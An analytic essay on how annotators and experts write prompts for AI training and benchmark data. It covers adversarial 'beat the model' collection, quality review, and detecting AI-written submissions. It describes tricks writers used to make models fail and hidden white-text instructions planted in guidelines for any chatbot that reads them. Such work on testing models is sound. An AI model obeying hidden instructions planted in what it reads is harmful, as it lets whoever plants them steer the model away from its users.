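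Attached documents raise a similar problem. The guidelines in *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand research papers, required question writers to read the whole paper first, prefer documents of 8,192 to 128,000 words, and avoid questions that a reader could answer by simple keyword matching. Without these rules, a writer in a hurry could pick a number from the abstract and ask for it. But people often give a model a long document because they want it to find one number. A training set built on these guidelines would have few such requests, and a model might learn to look for hidden complexity in a simple question.

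Annotators need separate instructions for conversations, because if they write both sides, or plan all the user's messages in advance, the later messages don't react to what the model said. He and colleagues had annotators create multi-turn prompts by talking to a real model and then writing the final instruction in response to its replies. Two of their categories required conversations. One tested whether a model remembers earlier instructions, in dialogues that averaged 7.7 turns. The other used dialogues that averaged 11.2 turns to test whether it follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user arrives.

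Both proved harder than single requests. GPT-5, in its full reasoning mode, met every criterion on 86.9% of the single-turn prompts, but on only 73.9% and 72.8% of the conversations. A brief that covers only single requests would miss those weaknesses. Requiring a set number of turns also has a drawback, because annotators must keep talking after a real user would have left satisfied. And if the model that replied in those conversations was weak, a stronger one will be trained on a history full of mistakes that it wouldn't have made.

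In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample brief for collecting preference data, writers receive a list of topics in their field and must write clear, concise prompts with correct spelling and grammar. The prompts should include any necessary context and be open-ended, without yes/no questions or "overly specific queries". The writers then rank the model's answers.

Clear wording makes two answers less likely to differ only because the model interpreted the prompt in two ways. But real users write less carefully, as the Danish search queries in *The Coverage Illusion* showed, and a model trained only on tidy prose may handle typing errors and missing words less well. The ban on yes/no questions has a clearer drawback, since people often ask them and a one-word answer is sometimes right. If every training prompt invites detail, the model isn't trained to answer briefly.

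Mercor warns against overly specific prompts, while XpertBench's experts had to describe everything in detail, but the two briefs serve different purposes. A ranker needs answers that differ, so the prompt should leave the model some freedom. XpertBench marks each answer against a list of criteria, most often 15 to 40 of them, so the prompt has to make clear what the answer should contain.

### Forbidden content and AI tools

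Most content rules exist to ensure that answers can be judged or to keep a project within its budget. XpertBench's reviewers removed prompts whose answers depended on personal taste. ProfBench accepted only prompts in English, without images or audio. Both rules are reasonable for a test with a stated scope, but if the instructions for writing training prompts include them, models will be trained on few requests for advice on a wedding speech or help reading a photographed invoice. Banning sensitive subjects would make prompts about them even scarcer than they already were among those InstructGPT's annotators wrote.

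Wang and colleagues banned language models at every stage of ProfBench. A developer that pays for human prompts doesn't want synthetic ones, which tend to be less varied. But a complete ban also excludes useful help. ProfBench's annotators came from eight countries and all had to write in English, and a model could have corrected a prompt's grammar without changing its substance.

The ban is also hard to enforce. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a study in which annotators compared research plans. After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers added warnings to the guidelines. They also hid instructions there in white text, which a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would read if an annotator pasted in the document. This method works only against annotators who paste in the text, not those who describe the task in their own words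 or ask a chatbot for ideas and type them out.

### How experts write prompts to order

The people who write these prompts for AI companies are increasingly professionals on short contracts. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former freelance journalist he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, along with the ideal answer to each and a detailed checklist that defined that answer. Each task took several hours. On ProfBench, where annotators also marked three models' answers against their criteria, each task took 10 to 20 hours.

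A task that takes a writer 10 to 20 hours is expensive at professional rates. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor claimed an average of $86 on its website. At that average, the writer's time would cost $860 to $1,720. Data companies therefore have a strong reason to shorten the work. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank.

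One of them, a retail expert, had to write requests for data dashboards that models couldn't fulfil. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software on her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human. Her brief forbade all of this, as is standard in the industry, but the AI's role would have been difficult to detect from the finished prompt. Her account alone can't show how common this is, but anyone working on the same terms has the same incentive.

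*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, suggests that short deadlines are common in data work generally. More than half of the respondents with an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, far below what most experts earn, so the figures may not apply to professional prompt writers.

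Secrecy affects the prompts more directly. Katya's managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Even if a brief asks for realistic users, a lawyer who doesn't know the product can't tell whether to write as a lawyer with a contract to review or as a tenant with a broken boiler. The lawyer will probably write as a lawyer, since she knows that work. Confidentiality agreements also keep the briefs secret, so outsiders can seldom check whether a model's odd habits began with an instruction to its prompt writers.

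Projects stop and start because of how developers buy data. According to Dzieza, a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry orders a batch of chemistry tasks, then pauses the work while it measures their effect. It may then want only organic chemists, or nothing more. This is a sensible way to choose prompts, since the developer sees what one batch achieved before it pays for the next. But it disperses the annotators who have just learned the brief. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and the company cancelled it a few days later. Longreads quotes a screenwriter, Fowler, who was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. If they ran one after another, each lasted less than two weeks on average, under half the time PLLuM spent just training a new annotator.

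## Writing prompts that a current model fails

Under some briefs, writers must write prompts that a particular model fails, and they can see the model's answers as they work. Researchers call this model-in-the-loop writing or adversarial data collection. The retail expert who had to write dashboard requests that models couldn't fulfil was doing a version of it.

### How the loop works

Suppose a writer drafts a prompt asking for the bicycle repairer's business plan, sends it to the model and reads the plan that comes back. If the plan shows that a shop opening in October will be £1,410 down by the end of February, the model has passed, and she has to change or drop the prompt. If the plan only arranges the figures under headings, she keeps the prompt and somebody writes a better answer. Ideally, a second person then checks that the prompt is reasonable and that the model's answer was bad.

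The main advantage is that writers spend their effort where the model is weak. If a model already handles nine ordinary requests in ten, a writer who can't see its answers will spend most of her time on requests that would barely improve it. The process also produces bad answers, which developers can pair with the corrected ones as preference data. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform for this kind of writing and argues for it on the further ground that a model's worst-case performance matters more than its average once people rely on it in critical systems.

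However, the resulting set reflects one model's faults and the writers' guesses about where to find them. A writer who discovers that the model miscounts the days between two dates can quickly produce twenty date problems and has little reason to look for other faults.

Luck also plays a part, because a chat model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. If the pass rate is $p$ and the writer tries $n$ rewordings that make no real difference, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

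$$1 - p^n.$$

If a model passes each of five rewordings 80% of the time, independently, there is a 67% chance that it fails at least one. A prompt that the model usually handles can therefore enter the set as a failure. Testing each wording several times would identify such prompts.

### What writers produce when they try to beat a model

The cleanest experiments on the method date from 2020 and 2021. The models in them could only pick an answer out of a passage or label a sentence, so they were far weaker than today's.

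Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, showed crowdworkers a Wikipedia passage and asked them to write a question and highlight the answer in the text. A model then highlighted its own answer, and a program compared the two by their overlap in words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the writer's answer} + \text{words in the model's answer}}.$$

If the model scored above 40%, it had succeeded and the writer had to try again. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the score was 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80%, so a trivial difference didn't count as a failure by the model.

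The researchers ran this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Writers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The questions also got harder for people, with other crowdworkers' answers overlapping with the writers' by 78.5% on the BiDAF questions and 73.7% on the RoBERTa ones.

Some of the failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, its answers were exactly right on 19.7% of the questions that the original BERT had failed. They suggest using several models when collecting questions so that the questions depend less on any one model, and Kiela and colleagues give the same advice.

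Trying to beat a model also changes what people ask about. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against another model called ELECTRA, or without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those facing a model earned 15 cents more for each question it got wrong. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of those written against BERT and 50 of those that BERT got wrong. The writers had probably noticed that BERT was good at finding dates. Some used tricks, such as asking for the number one digit below the largest number in the passage, although the instructions ruled out questions about a passage's structure.

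One remedy is to give writers real text to edit. On Dynabench, some writers edited a sentence from a product or service review until a model misjudged its sentiment, while others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences used more varied language. For chat prompts, writers could similarly start with a user's request from a log and change it until the model fails.

### Does training on the failures help?

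Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and measured the overlap between its answers and the writers':

| Training questions | Score on ordinary questions | Score on questions written to beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

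All three adversarial sets made RoBERTa much better at hard questions, but the stronger the model in the loop, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary ones. The questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, seem to offer the best tradeoff, since they brought nearly all of the gain and lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions by 2.8 points. Questions that a model fails are useful for training only if the model being trained can learn to answer them. BiDAF trained on the questions it had failed scored 11.6 on other questions of that kind, while BiDAF trained on ordinary questions scored 15.7.

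Training on questions written to beat a model did not lower its scores on ordinary questions when the training data also included ordinary ones. RoBERTa trained on about 88,000 ordinary questions scored 86.3 on ordinary questions and 26.7 on the hardest set. Adding the 10,000 questions written to beat RoBERTa raised these scores to 86.5 and 45.9.

The experiment by Kaushik and colleagues is a stricter test of the method, because writers were randomly assigned to work with or without a model and all saw the same passages. Its results are less favourable. Training on adversarial questions usually improved scores on other adversarial sets but lowered them on most of 12 datasets from elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten percentage points on six of them. Adding 23,100 older questions to each training set made the scores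 on that older data almost equal, but gaps remained on many of the other datasets. Ordinary data seems to preserve performance mainly on similar prompts, so developers who mix it in should choose data that matches the expected use.

Kaushik and colleagues also separated the effect of trying to beat the model from the effect of succeeding. They trained BERT either on the questions that had beaten it or on the same number per passage drawn at random from all the attempts. On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT answered 42.6% of questions exactly right after training on the successes, 51.9% after the random attempts and 56.4% after ordinary questions. Most of the drop in accuracy came from discarding the questions that BERT could answer. Wrong reference answers may explain part of this, because a question with a wrong reference answer is more likely to "beat"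 a model, and other crowdworkers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

These studies collected a single round of questions against each model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used 20 rounds. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. One group saw no model, another faced the same model throughout, and a third faced a model retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

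For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements gave the best training data. By the end, the model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, on a test that experts had written without a model. Old tricks stopped working after retraining, so writers had to find new ones, and their statements became longer and more varied. These statements cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but accuracy from ordinary statements had levelled off early, so buying more of them would probably not have matched the third group's results.

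The gain didn't carry over to other texts. The test covered the same ten paragraphs as the training data, and on two outside datasets all three methods scored about the same as the model they started from. Repeated rounds can apparently cover a small set of texts very thoroughly. But a general assistant isn't limited to a small set, and a developer can't tell from this experiment how many rounds one would need.

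### Failures that are the writer's mistake

A writer can also "beat" a model by being wrong. Let $e$ be the share of drafts with a wrong reference answer, and $f$ the model's failure rate on sound drafts. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the writer, the share of faulty prompts among those the writer keeps is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)f}.$$

Suppose 1% of drafts are faulty and the model fails all of them. If it also fails half of the sound drafts, 2% of the kept prompts are faulty. If it fails only 5% of the sound drafts, 17% of the kept prompts are faulty. Equally careful writers will therefore produce a worse set as the model improves.

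*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) applied the failure rule to recent models to build a set of very difficult academic questions for testing rather than training. Contributors submitted a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than guessing. The paper reports over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that passed this check and 2,500 remained after expert review.

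Errors remained too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the multi-step physics questions, which found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Even careful contributors could produce that rate. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and the models failed all of them, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions. Experts reviewed the questions after the models had attempted them and presumably removed some errors, so this isn't an estimate, but it shows how strongly the rule concentrates errors.

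Besides wrong answers, ambiguous questions and questions that give too little information to determine an answer can look like a model's failure. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists both among the faults in the same exam. Automatic filters that discard examples that are easy for a model have a similar weakness. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that one such filter kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels annotators disagreed about.

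A common safeguard is to require that people can answer the prompt. Bartolo and colleagues gave each test question to three more people and discarded it if none matched the writer's answer, which removed 12% of the BiDAF questions and 17% of the RoBERTa ones. But even a sound prompt may not stay harder for models than for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) found that models already outperformed people on Bamboogle, a set of questions meant to be difficult for models.

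### The NADA study

Open-ended requests often have no reference answer, so someone has to judge whether the model failed. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, took this approach in a field where judging requires expertise. They wanted a model to reason in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts in these and related fields, working in three teams, built an Arabic and English training set called NADA (Normative Alignment Data).

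An expert typed a question and saw answers from three models side by side in random order. One was a leading commercial model. The other two ran locally, and one of them was the model the researchers planned to train. The researchers had considered showing more answers, but the answers were long and the experts had to read them all. The expert rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers kept the prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable.

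The experts took some questions from public debate and teaching. For others, they started from a distinction that a good answer should draw, then looked for a prompt to test it. One such distinction is between points on which scholars agree and points on which they legitimately differ. To test it, a writer might ask "Why does Islam forbid music?" (an invented example), which presents a disputed ruling as settled. Other prompts tested whether a model could tell a moral assessment from practical advice, or notice an assumption built into the question. Starting from a distinction makes the writer's guess about the model's weakness explicit and gives reviewers something definite to check.

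The experts then wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or adapted material from other sources. They also used some model answers unchanged, and these make up 19.5% of the SFT set, which has 2,782 examples with 2,546 different prompts. The 5,386 preference pairs needed no separate round of annotation because the experts had already marked the bad answers. A prompt with one good answer and three rejected ones gave three pairs.

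Under the failure rule, a prompt could qualify even if the model due for training had answered it well. But 93% of the prompts in the preference set had at least two rejected answers, so most of them exposed a weakness that several models shared or set a standard that few models met. The teams didn't apply or record the rule consistently. For 303 of the SFT prompts (about 12%), the logs contain no answer marked unacceptable.

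#### How similar the prompts were

Sencar and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were by converting each into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. On average, 79.6% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours came from the same team, compared with 39.4% if the prompts were mixed at random. The teams shared a list of broad topics, but one team wrote roughly 100 questions on Zionism, and another wrote most of the questions about the Prophet's life. Seven other experts would have written quite a different set.

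They also compared the training prompts with 150 new prompts that the three team leads wrote for the evaluation. On a scale where random pairs score about 0 and identical prompts score 1, the median similarity between a new prompt and its nearest training prompt was 0.45, compared with 0.50 among the training prompts themselves. No new prompt repeated a training prompt word for word, though six were close rephrasings, so the evaluation covers new questions on familiar topics.

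#### What training on the set did

The researchers trained three versions of a four-billion-parameter model. The baseline used an existing mix of about 2.9 million SFT examples and 190,000 preference pairs. The second version added the NADA examples to the SFT data, where they made up about one example in a thousand, and the third also added the NADA preference pairs. The team leads then compared the models' answers to the 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. Nobody had chosen these prompts because models found them hard, so the test shows whether training on failures helps with other prompts in the same field.

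| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs. NADA SFT | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline vs. NADA SFT and preferences | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| NADA SFT vs. NADA SFT and preferences | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The gain from the SFT data is large for so few examples, and scores on standard Arabic and English benchmarks changed little. The gain from the preference pairs could easily be chance (p = .166), perhaps because the pairs contained little new material. All their prompts were already in the SFT set, and the preferred answer was expert-written in 91% of the pairs.

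The larger result is somewhat less convincing because the judges had helped define the standard and had led the teams that wrote the training data. They also rarely agreed on individual prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.142 across all comparisons. Still, each of the three judges preferred the SFT version to the baseline overall, by margins of 28 to 44 percentage points.

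Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The SFT version's answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and it won more often when its answer was longer relative to the baseline's. Some of the extra length was intended, because the experts wanted more context and more attention to scholarly disagreement. But a model trained to write longer answers of any kind might have won some of these comparisons too.

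These results do not show whether the failure rule helped, because no version was trained on prompts that the same experts chose without it. The baseline had no NADA data, so the SFT version added new topics, expert answers and longer answers along with prompts that models had failed. The study supports having experts write data in a field that a model handles badly, but writing the 2,546 questions they thought most important might have worked as well.

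The missing comparison may not take much extra work. The platform logged every prompt, including those the teams discarded because all three answers were satisfactory. The researchers could draw an equal number of prompts at random from this log, have the experts answer them to the same standard and length, and train a fourth model on them. Since BERT learned more from random attempts than from successful ones, there is no strong reason to expect the prompts that the model failed to produce a better model than the random ones.

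## Checking the quality of written prompts

When a model fails a prompt, the score doesn't show whether the prompt is difficult or flawed. Reviewers can tell by checking whether someone can answer the prompt as written, whether its meaning is clear and whether a real user might send it. They also need to know whether it adds anything to the prompts already collected, whether it appears in a test set and whether the person named as its writer wrote it. They can't check all of this by reading the prompt alone, because a copied or ghostwritten prompt can look good.

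### Answerable and clear

The PLLuM guidelines warn against a question asking whether the same price list applies to a second permit as to the first. The question would make sense in the middle of a conversation, but on its own it doesn't identify the permit. A reviewer can catch such prompts by asking someone who hasn't spoken to the writer to answer them using exactly what the model will see. If the task involves files or software, that person should also complete it in the same setup as the model, because no model can succeed if a required program is missing.

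This test misses gaps that the person fills without noticing. For example, a clerk in the permit office may know at once which price list the writer meant. The test can also reject good prompts that nobody can answer, such as a question with a deliberately false premise. The reviewer should ask what reply the writer wants, and reject the prompt only if no reply would be good.

An answerable prompt can still be ambiguous. *Task Fidelity Scaling Laws* (Crawford, 2026), a talk about the data company Snorkel AI's work on training tasks, describes tasks whose automatic tests require something the prompt never mentions. In an example from the talk's write-up, the prompt asks for a function that returns each name in a list once. Given Mina, Ari and Mina, a model's function returns Ari and Mina, in alphabetical order. The test marks this wrong because it requires the names in order of first appearance.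 The model did what the prompt asked, and one more sentence specifying the order would have prevented the failure.

A reviewer can look for hidden requirements by matching each thing the test checks to the words in the prompt that ask for it. If people will judge the answers, two of them can separately list what a good answer must contain and then compare lists. Neither method catches an assumption that everyone involved shares. For example, two American reviewers will probably both read "my flight is on 03/04" as 4 March, although a British user would mean 3 April.

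### Ambiguity on purpose

A vague prompt such as "Write a business plan" may be a mistake, or the writer may have left out details so that the model would ask for them. A writer who leaves something out on purpose should record what is missing and what a good reply would do. Otherwise a reviewer may try to fix the prompt by adding a detail, such as that the business is a bicycle shop.

The rest of the training data has to match that intention. In SFT, the example answer should be the question. Annotators comparing answers need to know that a short question can be better than a finished plan. In RL, if the rubric gave marks only for the contents of a plan, the question would score zero and training would discourage the model from asking.

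Asking isn't always the best reply, because questions cost the user time. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right, $C$ the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of answering a question. The model should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C > c.$$

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of guessing what kind of business the user wants a plan for. If a useless plan wastes five minutes, guessing wastes four and a half minutes on average. Answering a question takes the user ten seconds, so the model should ask. But if a user wants some dinner ideas and doesn't say how many, almost any number will do, and a question would only be annoying.

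Pęzik and colleagues had their annotators handle small omissions in other ways. If a request for a text lacked a detail such as a phone number, annotators put a placeholder in the answer. If a prompt didn't specify the length of a list, they could begin the answer by stating how many items it would give. These rules are sensible for emails and lists, but applying them to every prompt would teach a model to use placeholders even for essential details, such as the type of business in a business plan.

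### Realistic

Suppose a writer submits a prompt for a 61-word note to a neighbour that has exactly four commas, mentions a lighthouse and avoids the letter "e". A reviewer can ask the writer who would send this prompt and what they would do with the note. If the writer can't answer, they probably wrote the prompt to fill a quota.

However, an imaginative writer can invent a user for almost any request, and readers are bad at judging whether a prompt is realistic, as the ranking of political prompts showed. Comparing the whole set with a log of real requests is a more reliable way to tell whether it has too many knowledge questions or too few one-word queries. But it doesn't identify which prompts to remove, and it needs a log from the right kind of user.

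Reviewers can also make prompts less realistic by tidying them. The PLLuM guidelines allowed informal questions, and in dialogues they required correct grammar and politeness only from the model. A reviewer who corrects every typing error in the users' messages would remove mistakes that the guidelines allowed.

### Repetition and writer effects

A model may learn little more from two clear, realistic prompts than from one if the two are too similar. Prompts can become similar when writers follow the examples in their instructions. In Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, four of the 11 examples in the instructions asked for a name, in forms such as "What is the name of...", and so did 57% of the training questions that crowdworkers wrote.

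Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such repetition in 14 datasets, including Quoref. In each, they identified the most common wording pattern in the examples shown to writers. It appeared in 73% of the examples on average, and in about 60% of the data the writers produced. Some of the patterns, such as "What is" or "What did", would be common in any set of questions. They found better evidence that the examples caused the repetition by comparing instructions with and without examples for Quoref and a dataset of questions about time. The patterns were much rarer when writers saw no examples.

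Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on data that contained the pattern. On the six datasets where they tested two sizes of the T5 model, the smaller version scored an average of 8.6 points lower on test items without the pattern than on items with it, and the larger version scored 4.4 points lower. The larger version had only 770 million parameters, so today's models may be less sensitive to wording. But a set in which more than half the questions ask for a name still gives a model little practice at anything else. They recommend showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples.

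Individual writers also have habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained the language model BERT to identify who wrote a question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it recognised the five most prolific writers with scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the data.

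To find out whether this mattered, the researchers held out the OpenBookQA questions of five less prolific writers, trained BERT on the rest, and tested it on the held-out questions. They did this for five such groups of writers, and each time accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On CommonsenseQA and a third dataset, MNLI, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

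A low score on questions from writers excluded from the training data could also mean that those writers asked harder questions. The researchers checked this for each of the most prolific writers by moving 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the low scores came mostly from the model's unfamiliarity with the writer. The same change made little difference on MNLI, where 380 people wrote about 400,000 examples and nobody wrote more than a tenth of them.

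These writers supplied answer options as well as questions, so BERT could learn how a particular person invents wrong answers. Prompts without answers offer fewer such clues, and the effect on a chat model is probably smaller. But writers still have distinctive habits, as the clustering of each team's prompts in the 2026 NADA set showed. Sencar and colleagues did not train a model with just one team's prompts left out, so it is unclear whether this clustering makes the model worse at answering other people's questions.

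Counting how many prompts start with the same words would have exposed Quoref's problem, and software that compares meanings can find rephrased duplicates. Both methods can miss prompts that share an underlying structure. For example, a question about a tenancy and one about a pregnancy may both be answered by counting the days between two dates. Limiting how many prompts each writer contributes, as XpertBench does, doesn't prevent writers from imitating an example they have all seen.

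### Leaks from test sets

A writer who runs out of ideas may copy a question from an old exam and change the names. If a benchmark contains the same question, the trained model's score will partly reflect having trained on it. Developers can search known benchmarks for long runs of words that also appear in a prompt, and for questions with a similar meaning. The word search misses translations and thorough rewrites, while the search by meaning may miss a puzzle moved to a new setting. Neither works on a benchmark that the developer can't see, or on one that somebody later builds from the same exam.

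It is easier to keep test questions out from the start. When Pęzik and colleagues converted existing datasets into prompts, they used only the portions set aside for training. But this doesn't help if the same people write both the training prompts and the test.

In *LIMA*, a study of fine-tuning on very little data, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid that problem by dividing themselves into two groups, one to write training prompts and one to write test prompts. They admit that the groups had "significant contact" beforehand and that the resulting prompts reflect some shared ideas. A word search would not detect those shared ideas. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets, and those people should probably also work from different examples.

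### Who really wrote it

A developer may pay for a human-written prompt and receive text that the writer pasted from a chatbot. The writer may also be someone other than the account holder. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Companies such as Outlier pay according to local wages, so a European account can earn far more than one from a poorer country. A prompt recorded as the work of a native German speaker in Berlin may therefore come from someone who has never lived there.

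The first measurements of AI use among crowdworkers date from 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary for 46 summaries of medical abstracts. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten AI summaries the researchers had generated themselves. They then trained their own detector on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on human summaries from before ChatGPT existed. It indicated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the new summaries.

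A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent this with 720 workers on another platform, Prolific. Without precautions, estimated AI use was 27.6%. Directly asking workers not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced this to 15.9%. Asking them to write "in your own words" made almost no difference. When asked afterwards whether they had used AI, only 11 of the 31 workers with near-certain signs of it, such as an impossibly fast finish or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

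The AI-written summaries kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for human-written ones, but they were much more alike. Workers who wrote their own summaries after being asked directly not to use AI also kept fewer key terms than those who weren't asked. A reviewer who reads one prompt at a time could well prefer the AI-written ones and approve a monotonous set. The percentages don't carry over to prompt writing, because summarizing is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot.

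More recent evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. This figure doesn't show what share of the texts were AI-written. It may be too high if researchers who had met the problem were more likely to respond, and it leaves out AI use that nobody noticed. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

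The two most common signs were an AI-like style and an unusually fast finish, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports similar signs from contractors on OpenAI projects, some of whom lost their jobs for using AI. They seem to have mainly rated and reviewed answers, but the same checks could apply to prompts. An internal document tells reviewers not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue".

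Judging by an overall pattern is still subjective. A reviewer may pass someone who waits ten minutes and asks the chatbot for a more human style, as the retail expert at Mercor did, and reject an honest writer who works fast and likes dashes. Recording keystrokes shows when a worker pastes in text, but not when she retypes it from a phone. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that a company that disables pasting can no longer use it as a clue.

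### Review by an experienced reader

At PLLuM, experienced "super-annotators", all with PhDs, reviewed every instruction and told the annotators what to fix. The teams also met weekly to discuss difficult tasks. Pęzik and colleagues deliberately didn't calculate agreement scores, which measure how often annotators give the same answer. Such scores suit labeling tasks with a definite answer, but two annotators who each write a request for an email will produce different requests, and both may be excellent.

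This is a good reason not to measure agreement between writers, but it doesn't apply to reviewers. Each review ends in a decision to accept, correct or reject, and two reviewers can make that decision separately about the same prompt. If they often disagree, the guidelines are unclear or the decision depends on taste. With one reviewer per prompt, nobody would notice these problems, and the reviewer's preferences could shape the whole set much as a prolific writer's would. A second reviewer could check a random sample with little extra work. Crawford describes how Snorkel compares experts' judgements with those of language models using the same rubric, but he gives no agreement figures.

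Feedback is the main advantage of the PLLuM method, because an annotator who learns why a prompt failed can write the next one better. But explaining a suspicion of AI use would help people hide it, so the document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to do so. If a company checks for quality and AI use in the same review, an honest writer may receive a rejection with no reason and repeat the mistake, so it would be better to keep the two checks separate.

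Large projects may be able to review only a sample. If a share $f$ of prompts has some fault and a reviewer reads $n$ at random, the chance that she sees no example of it is about

$$(1-f)^n.$$

A random sample of 20 prompts has a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of the data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's developers closely examined 180 examples when they checked the fine-tuning data for their chat models. A sample of that size would still miss a fault that affects 1% of the data about 16% of the time. The developers also found that data from different suppliers produced models of markedly different quality, which is a reason to sample each supplier's data separately. To find rare faults, reviewers can start with the prompts that every model fails, since broken prompts tend to be among them.

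### Does quality matter more than quantity?

Careful review costs money that could buy more prompts. LIMA is the best-known argument for spending it on quality. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples: 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange, 200 they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing collection. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. More often than not, they also preferred its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 synthetic examples. LIMA concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering.

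LIMA tested how the quality and variety of training data affected a smaller model, with ChatGPT grading the model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange data for quality raised the average grade by about half a point, but most of the filters concerned the answers, such as their length and tone. The most direct test of prompts compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where people ask all sorts of questions, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Both sets had good answers, but the model trained on the more varied Stack Exchange prompts was significantly better. The two websites differ in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

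Using up to 16 times as much data from one source, Stack Exchange, brought no improvement. But adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single requests, which lacked that type of data, raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. When more prompts of one type no longer help, it is better to stop collecting them and look for types that are missing.

*Llama 2* supports both sides. Meta set aside millions of examples from other organisations' datasets and got better results with fewer, higher-quality examples of its own. It stopped at 27,540, partly because the model's answers were by then often as good as the annotators'. It then put more effort into preference data, collecting over 1.4 million comparisons for which annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. The reward models were still improving with more data when the report came out. Comparisons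 probably remained useful for longer because a comparison mainly shows which answer is better, while a written answer contains hundreds of words to learn from.

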